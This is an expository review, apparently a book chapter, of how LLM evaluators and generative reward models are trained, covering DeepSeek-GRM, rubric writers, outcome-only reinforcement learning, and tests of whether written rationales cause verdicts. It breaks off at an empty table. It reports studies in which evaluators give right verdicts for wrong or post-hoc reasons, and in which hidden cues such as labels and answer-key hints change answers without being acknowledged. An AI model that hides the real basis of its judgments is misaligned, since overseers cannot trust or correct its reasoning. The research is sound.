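Training starts with what Liu and colleagues call rejective fine-tuning. A DeepSeek model makes three attempts at judging the answers to each question, each time writing principles, a critique and scores. The researchers discard every attempt that did not give the highest score to the answer already labeled best. They also drop questions that the model got right all three times as too easy. The new model then learns to imitate the remaining attempts.

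Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. For a question with two or more answers, the rule is:

reward = 1 if the best answer scores higher than every other answer

reward = −1 otherwise

Under this rule, the reward doesn't depend on the principles. Suppose the model writes "accuracy matters most" but picks the right answer because it is longer. It gets a reward of 1, the same as if it had checked the facts. If it checks the facts carefully but the label is wrong, it gets −1.

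Once trained, the model can judge the answers to a question several times, in shuffled order, and add up the scores. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, the meta RM, to discard poor attempts before the scores are added. They describe it as identifying whether the principles and critique are correct, but they trained it on labels that show only whether the scores picked the right answer.

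They suggest that voting helps because each set of principles offers another perspective. Their worked example doesn't fit this well. Two programs compute a sequence of numbers, and one of them adds a term it shouldn't. DeepSeek-GRM judged them three times:

| Attempt | Faulty program | Correct program | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 40% |
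| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The correct program won the vote, but the model gave correctness the same weight every time. On the first attempt, it thought there was an error in both programs. It did better later because it read the code better, and the principles had little to do with it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that most of the principles were sound in a sample of wrong verdicts. The model had usually misjudged a complex or specialised answer, though its weights sometimes led to the wrong verdict.

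With 32 votes and the meta RM, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 72.8 percent on four tests of reward models, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.3. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that their evaluator, Mix-GRM, averaged 79.4 percent on five tests, against 65.2 for a smaller version of DeepSeek-GRM. Mix-GRM's reinforcement learning also rewards only agreement with the label.

### Choosing principles with the answer key

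Before building DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help a model judge answers. They used Chat Hard, a set of difficult pairs of chat answers, and IFEval, which is about whether answers follow explicit instructions. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each question. The researchers kept the principles from attempts that picked the right answer and gave these filtered principles to GPT-4o and to Gemma-2-27B, a smaller Google model. They later tested GPT-4o with principles that DeepSeek-GRM wrote. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

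| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma, Chat Hard | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| The model's own | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with its own principles as without them, but the principles could still have changed many of its verdicts. For example, a tenth could have gone from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy because they wanted to know whether principles improve verdicts, and it is the right measure for that question. To find out whether principles influence verdicts, they would have to count how many changed.

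Filtered principles raised accuracy for both models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that proper principles guide the scoring better. But the filter used the answer key for the same questions. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of the tides, and one answer compares the sea to water sloshing in a bath while the other gives the equations. "Use vivid comparisons" and "state the physics exactly" are both reasonable principles. If the answer key lists the bath comparison as the better answer, the filter keeps the principle about comparisons, and that principle gives the next model a hint about the correct choice. In ordinary use there is no answer key, so nobody can choose principles this way.

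A filter of this kind also keeps principles that had nothing to do with the verdict. An evaluator that always picks the first answer will be right about half the time, and the filter will approve whatever principles it wrote in those cases. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this problem in *Writing-Zero*, which adapted DeepSeek-GRM's design to creative writing. The model that wrote their first training examples gave the first answer the higher score about 60 percent of the time, so they kept a pair only if the model picked the right answer in both orders. This removes many lucky verdicts, but it can't remove a bias towards length, since the longer answer is longer in either order.

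GPT-4o's accuracy rose by less than two points, which is surprisingly little given that the principles were filtered using the answer key. Every filtered principle had already accompanied a right verdict on the same question. If principles largely determined verdicts, supplying them again should have reproduced those verdicts and corrected most of the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time. Either there were few such questions, because GPT-4o gave the same verdict whatever principles it wrote, or supplying the principles didn't reproduce the right verdict. In both cases, the principles had little influence on GPT-4o's choices.

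Gemma gained much more on Chat Hard. Its own principles raised its accuracy from 59.1 to 64.0 percent, and the filtered ones raised it to 68.0. But the filtered principles came from GPT-4o, so the last four points may be due to the stronger model and not to the filter. Giving Gemma some of GPT-4o's unfiltered principles would separate the two. A more useful comparison would use principles from the attempts in which GPT-4o picked the wrong answer. These come from the same model and are similar in length, so if Gemma's accuracy with them fell well below 68.0, the difference would have to come from their content.

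### Content or extra computation?

The main evidence that principles help DeepSeek-GRM is that it scores lower without them. Removing principle generation lowers its average from 69.9 to 67.5 percent when it judges each question once, and from 70.6 to 68.0 percent with eight votes. Scores fall on all four tests.

This shows that writing principles helps, but not that it helps because of what the principles say. A language model does more computation with every word it writes, and it can use that computation to compare the answers even if the words are bland. Also, if the researchers trained the model to write principles and prevented it from doing so only during the test, the unfamiliar format might have lowered its accuracy.

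As a control, an experimenter could replace the model's principles with ones of the same length that it wrote for an unrelated question, or with meaningless filler text. If accuracy stayed near 69.9 percent, extra computation would explain the benefit. If it fell to 67.5 percent or lower, the content would matter. A stricter test would supply principles that favour the other answer and check whether the verdict changes to match.

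GPT-4o did better with DeepSeek-GRM's principles than with its own, by 2.2 points on Chat Hard and 2.7 on IFEval. It had principles in both cases, so their content probably made the difference. But DeepSeek-GRM wrote its principles after reading both answers, and it had learned in training which kinds of answer tend to win. Its principles may have indicated to GPT-4o which answer DeepSeek-GRM preferred, without indicating anything about what makes an answer good.

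Writing more before judging does not reliably make a model more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote far more than DeepSeek-GRM and still did slightly worse on a sample of 300 questions, though it did better on reasoning tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained versions of the same evaluator to write longer rationales of two kinds. Covering more principles raised accuracy on matters of preference from 68.2 to 69.3 percent but lowered it on questions with a correct answer from 72.2 to 70.2 percent. Working out a solution before judging lowered accuracy on preferences and raised it on questions with a correct answer. Since each kind of longer rationale helped on only one type of question, the content of a rationale seems to matter, and not just its length. But this comparison is between kinds of reasoning, and doesn't show that any particular principle decides a verdict.

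A written critique can also have very little effect on the score. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with CLoud, an evaluator that writes a critique and then produces its score directly as a number. CLoud's critiques varied a lot between attempts, but its scores hardly changed, and eight votes raised its average by only 0.3 points. The critiques may have made the same points in different words. If they made different points, then what CLoud wrote had little effect on its scores.

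### Principles written for a known verdict

The model that produced the first training examples often failed to pick the right answer, so Liu and colleagues also ran it with the best answer named in its instructions. The model wrote principles, a critique and scores as usual. They call this hinted sampling, and they discarded a hinted attempt only if its scores did not favour the named answer.

A hinted rationale is a rationalization, because the verdict came from the label, but it isn't necessarily a bad rationale. Someone who looks up the solution to a chess puzzle may then see exactly why the move wins, or may just write that it "puts pressure on the king". Liu and colleagues found that the critiques from hinted attempts sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that is told which of two proofs is correct can call that proof rigorous without finding the mistake in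 the other.

Hinted examples still improved the model's verdicts. The figures below are for the model before reinforcement learning.

| Training examples with principles | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hinted and ordinary | 68.8% |
| Ordinary only | 68.0% |
| Hinted only | 67.4% |
| Neither | 66.1% |

So training on rationales written to fit a known verdict can make a model more accurate, much as Cushman argues that invented reasons can improve people's later decisions. But each example also contains the right scores, and the model may have learned from those alone. The researchers could test this by swapping the principles between questions and training again. If the hinted examples still raised accuracy by 1.3 points, the principles would have contributed nothing to the gain.

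Hinted sampling may also have made DeepSeek-GRM more inclined to choose an answer early and then write principles that suit it. The model gets no hints in use, but it was trained to imitate text written after the best answer had been revealed. An experimenter could test for this effect by training one model with hinted examples and one without, then replacing the principles each model writes and comparing how much their verdicts change.

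A more recent system avoids the hints. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, had a strong model write criteria from the question alone and then judge each answer separately, without seeing the label. They used the labels only afterwards, to select 30,310 of 41,388 pairs for training. They say the resulting text "records how it reached a judgment" and doesn't justify a known outcome. The model couldn't have been justifying an outcome it hadn't seen, but that doesn't show that the text records how it reached its judgment. The model could have liked an answer for some unstated reason and written a rationale to fit its own verdict, and if the verdict was right, the example could pass the filter.

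### Models that apply their own rubrics

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied rubric writing and scoring as separate stages, using a framework called GER-Eval. A model reads a task description, such as summarising news articles, and writes between five and eight criteria, each with a definition and a scale. It then scores texts on one criterion at a time. The same rubric covers every text in the task, so the model can't adjust it to suit one of them.

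The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, on chat answers, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. To measure consistency, they had the models score the same texts with and without worked examples in the instructions, and checked how often the two scores agreed. Across all models and tasks, agreement averaged 69 percent with the models' own criteria and 71 percent with human ones. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones.

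Even perfect consistency would not show that a criterion produced the scores. A teacher who forms one overall impression of each essay and writes the same mark under "structure", "style" and "argument" is perfectly consistent. Her marks would stay the same if someone replaced "style" with "originality". Siro and colleagues measured whether scores were stable and whether they matched those of people and other models, but did not test whether replacing one criterion with another changed a text's score.

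They did have several models apply the same criteria. Different models mostly ranked the texts alike when they used criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written for dialogue, but they hardly agreed when they used criteria for biomedical summaries. On GPT-4o's criterion of accuracy, the correlations between models ranged from −0.15 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The wording of the criteria alone therefore can't have determined the scores. Some models may have lacked the knowledge to check the facts and relied on something else, such as fluency. The agreement on dialogue doesn't prove that the criteria shaped the scores there either, because models with similar tastes would agree whatever the criteria said.

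Chen and colleagues conclude from this study that writing a rubric once and using it for all models is a flawed method. Their conclusion is fair for the biomedical summaries but too broad for dialogue, where the rubrics transferred well.

### Separating the rubric writer from the scorer

Liu and colleagues suggested that future systems could write principles in advance and leave the scoring to a separate step. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a simple version that calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model sees only the user's request and writes four to seven yes-or-no questions. In the second, it uses these questions to choose between two answers.

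This gives the rubric writer a partial veil of ignorance, but its general preferences can still shape the rubric. A model biased toward long answers may include "sufficient detail" in every rubric.

Rubrics written in this way do influence verdicts, sometimes for the worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that in all four of its comparisons, they lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points relative to using no rubric. Better rubrics can raise accuracy. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the evaluators fixed and replaced the models' rubrics with human ones, which raised accuracy by 27 points. The people who wrote those rubrics had not seen the answers, so they couldn't have favoured the right one. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the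 gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

So a separately written rubric can be a cause of the verdict. But the scorer still decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and two scorers can reach opposite conclusions from the same one. In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. Their system, ReVeR, and the older Rubric-ARM both correctly recorded this as a strict rule. Answer A contained 16 p's and answer B contained 13. ReVeR's scorer counted them with a short program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's scorer only read the answers, and it chose B every time, even though the rule was prominent in its rationale and favoured A. When A came first, it wrote that only B had enough p's. When B came first, it wrote that neither did but that B came closer.

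ReVeR also leaves less to the scorer at the end. It divides its criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and graded criteria, which get marks from 0 to 100. A fixed formula then combines them:

score = number of hard rules met + (sum of graded marks) / (101 × number of graded criteria)

The second part is always below 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in the graded marks. In the college example, A scored 3.10 and B scored 2.00. Here the score is calculated from the marks, whereas DeepSeek-GRM can state its weights and then write a score that doesn't follow from them.

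The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that each mark depends only on its own criterion. A program can count p's, but a model has to judge whether a story is vivid, and a favorable judgment of the whole story may raise that mark. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an answer's mark on one criterion can shift when the scorer considers different criteria alongside it, even though neither that criterion nor the answer has changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the text of a rubric predicts evaluators' verdicts better than chance even without the answer. This is less troubling and may be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet than others.

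Training can also undo part of the separation. Liu and Wang trained a second version of their rubric writer, rewarding it when its rubrics led the scorer to the labelled answer. The writer still saw only the question, but the labels now influenced which criteria it learned to write. On instruction-following questions, the overlap between its rubrics and those of human experts fell from 46.3 to 38.1, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Accuracy on the same questions barely changed, rising from 61.0 to 62.1 percent.

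The reason is that a tie between two answers earns no reward, and graded criteria can separate answers that hard rules score equally. The writer therefore dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy. Such a rubric may still pick the better of two Spanish answers, but it could also score an excellent answer in English highly.

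## What happens to written reasons when only the verdict is trained

Training on labels made Liu and Wang's rubrics less like those of human experts, and it can also make a whole rationale less like an expert's. Outcome-only training, as in DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning, rewards an evaluator for the right verdict regardless of what else it wrote. Since early 2026, several teams have measured how this affects the written reasons, and they usually find that the reasons get worse as the verdicts get better.

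### Why the rationale is free to drift

In the usual method, the evaluator makes several attempts at judging the same pair of answers. Training compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the group:

push = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive push makes every word of the attempt more likely in future. Suppose six of eight attempts pick the better answer and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every word in the six right attempts gets a push of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58, whether or not the attempt checked the facts.

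Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this is a bigger problem for evaluators than for models solving maths problems. An evaluator choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model that gets 4,617 as the answer to a hard problem has probably reasoned well. They compared evaluators' critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, they classed the critique as flawed in 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 44 percent of a small specialised evaluator's. In maths, they found that right answers with bad reasoning were very rare.

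The small number of possible verdicts can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether worked maths solutions were correct, which is also a choice between two verdicts. The models marked each step as valid or invalid before giving an overall verdict, and only that verdict earned a reward. Yet a small Qwen model's score on finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Checking the steps helped the model reach the right verdict, so the reward for correct verdicts also reinforced the checking.

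Fan and colleagues derive a minimum for how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I ≥ H(outcome | first reading) − H_b(e) − H(outcome | steps and first reading)

Here I is the information about the steps, in bits, that the reasoning adds to whatever the model has worked out before writing. H is uncertainty, and H_b(e) is the uncertainty at an error rate of e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning which steps were valid.

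Suppose a model has no idea at first whether a solution is correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After writing, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, so H_b(e) is 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about them. Now take an evaluator of chat answers that can pick the preferred answer 75 percent of the time at a glance, perhaps from its length, and is still right 75 percent of the time after writing. Its initial uncertainty and H_b(e) are both 0.81 bits, so the formula guarantees nothing. The evaluator may still write careful checks, but it can get the same reward without them.

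### Counting the human reasons an evaluator finds

Finding out whether rationales do get worse requires a way to score them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the human annotators' reasons an evaluator also gives. The reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of AI answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into single points, leaving out vague remarks and repetition, and the researchers kept the pairs with three to seven points.

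The evaluator lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model then scores from 0 to 1 how fully each of these reasons covers each human one. A reason can count towards only one human point, since otherwise "B follows the instructions better" might get credit for the word limit, the format and the missing product name all at once. A program finds the matching with the highest total score, S, and the measure is

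rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (S / number of human reasons)

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100. The annotators preferred answer B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

| Human reason | Found by o3 | Found by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
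| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Yes | No |
| Rationale consistency | 0.75 | 0 |

o3-mini liked B's emoji and clearly labelled options. It also praised B for putting "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and criticised A for not mentioning the limit. The real problem was that three of A's four ads exceed the limit if the hashtags count. o3 noticed this, and it also acknowledged the one human point that counts against B.

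The best of 19 models scored about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. Using a different model to do the matching hardly changed the scores.

A score of 0.4 is better than it looks. Every model had to list the same number of reasons, such as five, and a list of five can't score above 5/7 on a pair with seven human points. People also disagree with each other, so a second annotator's score would be a fairer target than 1. When Wang, Liu and colleagues had three annotators label each of 350 creative-writing samples, only 207 remained after they removed the ones the annotators disagreed on.

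The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and o3-mini's remarks about emoji are not evidence that it was pretending.

### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen3 models. They rewarded one version for its verdict alone. For the other, they multiplied the verdict reward (0 or 1) by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the list. If there are four human reasons and the evaluator's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

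| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The training data came from HelpSteer3, and the 12-point improvement there shrank to 1.4 points on creative writing. The model may mostly have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. But some of the benefit carried over, because training on reasons prevented the decline on creative writing.

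Outcome-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18 to 62 percent. With training on reasons, the share was below 0.1 percent. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the one-sided praise shows that the evaluator often picks a winner first and then praises it. The evaluator could also have compared the answers without writing the comparison down, which would make its reasons less informative but not false.

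The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. So a model can learn to write the reasons people give without basing its verdicts on them, and the researchers needed to reward both the reasons and the verdicts.

The evaluator trained on both was more accurate than the one trained on verdicts alone. For the larger model, accuracy was 87.1 percent, compared with 84.9 percent, on RM-Bench, where the worse answer is often the more polished one. On JudgeBench, which tests harder judgments, it was 82.0 percent, compared with 75.7 percent. The training therefore affected the verdicts as well as the wording.

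### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure how often an evaluator is right but gives a rationale that doesn't match a reference rationale:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a mismatched rationale / all right verdicts

For example, a user says he froze during a presentation. An evaluator correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one about the amygdala, but the reason it writes is that the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. The reference rationale cites empathy, so the evaluator's reason counts as spurious.

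Outcome-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the model's spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Spurious correctness rose by about nine points on each of two other tests. The 8-billion-parameter model's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points on the other tests, so large increases aren't inevitable.

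The R-Align method gives a reward only if the verdict is right and the rationale matches. With this method, the larger model had 76.3 percent accuracy and 29.2 percent spurious correctness.

Lai and colleagues also used the evaluators to train another model. Qwen3-14B and an evaluator called RRM-32B were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, but spurious correctness was 40 percent for Qwen3-14B and 59 percent for RRM-32B. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned rising rewards but got worse on outside tests. Across all the evaluators, the share of verdicts that were right and had a matching rationale correlated at 0.95 with later results, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone.

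That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six evaluators give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, a difference that means little with so few evaluators. RRM-32B's failure is still striking, and its accuracy did not predict it, but RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training as well as in its rationales. The comparison between training methods is better evidence because each pair of evaluators started from the same model. At both sizes, R-Align's evaluator produced a better model than the outcome-only evaluator, by a little over two points on average.

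The reference rationales are a weaker part of the study. For two of the three tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote them after being told which answer was better, so those references are themselves rationalizations. The same model then decided whether other rationales matched them. As might be expected given this overlap, its own spurious correctness was the lowest of any model, between 1.6 and 5.6 percent. Human annotators checked 53 of its matching decisions and mostly agreed, but this doesn't show that the references gave the right reasons.

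Lai and colleagues accept that several valid lines of reasoning may lead to the same verdict. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail the test. But strong models may agree with Gemini because they learned from similar data.

### Judging each criterion without the final verdict

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, check an evaluator's judgment on each criterion separately. Their system, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria and says whether each one favours answer A, answer B or neither. It then gives a final verdict. During training, a separate model called the probe sees the question, both answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer that criterion favours. It sees neither the other criteria nor any of STEP-GRM's verdicts. The reward is

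reward = V + C + 0.2 × F

where V is 1 for the right final verdict and 0 otherwise, C is the share of criteria on which the probe agrees, and F is a score for following the required format.

Suppose an evaluator writes four criteria, marks them all as favouring A, and correctly chooses A. According to the probe, two favour A, one favours B and one favours neither. With full marks for format, the evaluator's reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If it had matched the probe on all four criteria, its reward would have been 2.2. Outcome-only training would have given both attempts the same reward. An attempt with the wrong verdict can receive up to 1.2 here, but would receive nothing under R-Align.

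A second part of the training helps STEP-GRM choose its criteria. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word if it had seen a good reference rubric, and reinforces the words that the rubric makes more likely. When in use, the evaluator runs without the reference rubrics or the probe.

The researchers tested the results against human feedback from HelpSteer3, which another model had converted into criteria and verdicts.

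| Training | Final verdicts right | Criteria like the human ones | Single-criterion verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Then outcome-only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Then STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
| Then STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Then full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

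Outcome-only training improved the final verdicts but made the single-criterion verdicts worse. The two parts of STEP-GRM, the probe and the reference rubrics, mostly worked as intended. Removing the probe lowered scores on single criteria by more than nine points, and removing the reference rubrics made the criteria less like the human ones.

Without the probe's reward, the training curves for verdicts and rationales diverge. The reward for final verdicts rises steadily while agreement with the probe falls sharply. Adding the probe's reward keeps agreement stable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained only on outcomes learns to skew its judgments on individual criteria to favour its final choice. They could check this by counting how many criteria favour the eventual winner before and after training.

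Even if they are right, the criteria may still affect the verdict. Outcome-only training strengthens wording that leads to right verdicts. Wording with no effect on the verdict would appear before right and wrong verdicts equally often, so training should change it only at random, apart from side effects of other changes in the model. But suppose writing "favours A" beside every criterion makes the evaluator more likely to choose A. An evaluator that correctly leans towards A will then get more reward if it marks every criterion that way. This would be selection, in which a hidden preference determines the reasons and the reasons lead to the verdict. The curves would look the same if the evaluator had chosen A first and filled in the criteria to match.

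### Good reasons and real reasons

None of these measures tests whether the reasons produced the verdict. o3-mini may really have chosen answer B for its emoji. If so, its rationale was faithful and scored 0 because the reasons were bad. o3 could have chosen B for its layout, found the better reasons afterwards, and still have scored 0.75.

Training on human reasons could therefore hide a fault. When the evaluator preferred the sympathetic answer for its bullet points, its developers could see the problem in its written reasons. If it learns to write about empathy but still favours bullet points, its spurious correctness will fall and the developers will lose that warning. The gains on RM-Bench suggest that this isn't all that happened in Wang, Liu and colleagues' study, since an evaluator that still relied on polish should have kept failing there.

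An evaluator may also have a good reason that people missed. Suppose annotators prefer one program for its clear comments, while the evaluator prefers it because the other crashes on an empty list. The evaluator's reason is better, but it gets no credit for it. This will happen more often as evaluators become better than annotators at finding mistakes. The annotators' stated reasons may not be their real ones either, because people readily defend choices they never made.

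STEP-GRM's probe avoids some of these problems because it can assess a criterion that no annotator thought of. But it learned from the rationales of a much larger Qwen model, and the researchers kept only those whose final verdict matched the label. The larger model wrote its single-criterion verdicts and its final verdict in one text, so its overall preference may have influenced all of them. The probe could have learned the same bias. It doesn't get the final verdict, but it gets both answers and may favour whichever seems better overall.

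The researchers found that their trained probe, with 4 billion parameters, produced a more accurate evaluator than an untrained probe with 32 billion. They attribute this to the probe learning its task in training, but it may also have learned the larger model's preferences.

### Making a few human critiques go further

Human critiques are expensive, so most datasets contain only labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for 12,000 pairs of answers and only labels for another 48,000. They trained one helper model on the critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and used it on all 60,000 pairs. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the evaluator's critique:

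critique score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If a critique matches two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the point it got wrong would have raised the score to 4/6, or 0.67, so the evaluator does better to omit a point than to get it wrong. The evaluator's reward is zero for a wrong verdict, and 1 plus a multiple of the critique score for a right one.

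When Li and colleagues removed the critique score from the reward of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17 to 26 percent. Accuracy fell on six of seven tests.

If every attempt at a pair of answers gives the wrong verdict, EnGRICH shows the evaluator which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. Training keeps the new attempt if its verdict is right. The points might have led the evaluator to the right verdict, but some second attempts would succeed without them. Retries with feedback about a different pair would show how many second attempts succeed without relevant feedback.

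Li and colleagues also tested whether the critiques are useful by giving them to other models, which revised answers to maths, programming and general questions. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other evaluators. This is a better test of quality than resemblance to human critiques, because a critique that identifies a real bug helps even if no annotator noticed the bug. But the test doesn't show that the bug determined the evaluator's verdict.

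### Does the critique support the verdict?

Another way to assess a rationale is to check whether it supports the evaluator's verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes such a check for models that decide whether a program meets its requirements. GPT-4o reads the verdict and the rationale and labels them consistent, contradictory or unclear, regardless of whether the program is any good. They are contradictory if, for example, the reviewer argues that the program meets every requirement and then rejects it.

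If the stated reasons contradict the verdict, that is good evidence that they did not produce it, at least not in the way their content implies. Consistency between the two is much weaker evidence that the reasons produced the verdict, because a competent rationalization would also be consistent with it.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written before and after the verdict. The evaluators decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met set criteria, and a larger model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often. Developers who chose the format with the most consistent critiques and verdicts would therefore usually have chosen the one in which the written reasons could not have influenced the verdict.

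That may have been a reasonable choice. Giving the verdict first produced the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight settings, and it gave the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons when the researchers trained other models on the evaluators' scores. The researchers suggest that a weaker evaluator can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. If so, the critique is the real reason for the verdict, and the evaluator would have judged better without it.

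## Changing irrelevant cues while the judged texts stay the same

A critique can support its verdict well even though something else decided the verdict. An experimenter can look for such an influence by keeping the judged texts the same and changing a cue, such as a label describing the author. Suppose an evaluator prefers answer A when A is labeled as an expert's work, then prefers answer B when the experimenter moves the label to B. Each time, it writes that the winner is clearer and more accurate. Only the label changed, so the label made the difference, but the evaluator never mentions it. Its rationales are therefore not faithful.

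The experimenter also has to rule out chance, since verdicts vary from run to run.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

The method comes from research on how models answer multiple-choice questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of earlier answers. "Lie to Me" (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers but never appeared in their written reasoning. "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time.

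Young gave 498 questions to 12 open reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, another model checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rates for single models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. They also depended on the type of hint. (The sixth hint only reordered the options, and it rarely worked.)

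| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least, their own earlier verdict and an author's standing, are the ones most like what an evaluator might see in ordinary use.

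These rates vary between studies and with the method of checking. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that changed its answers, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young checked with keyword searches backed by a panel of three models, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. A model may mention the professor and then present its answer as its own conclusion, which counts as an acknowledgment only under this looser standard.

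A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer may be only a line or two long, and it leaves out most of the thinking, including parts the model has no reason to hide. Whatever the cause, people who read only an evaluator's final rationale could miss an influence that appears explicitly in its thinking.

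### Labels on competing answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the method to evaluators. GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 pairs. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first in 42. At least 30 verdicts therefore changed, yet none of the rationales mentioned the dates.

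*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used six evaluators and more kinds of label, on both factual answers and short stories. The shift in this table is the change, in percentage points, in how often the evaluator chose the first text after the labels were swapped.

| Evaluator | Label | Texts | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
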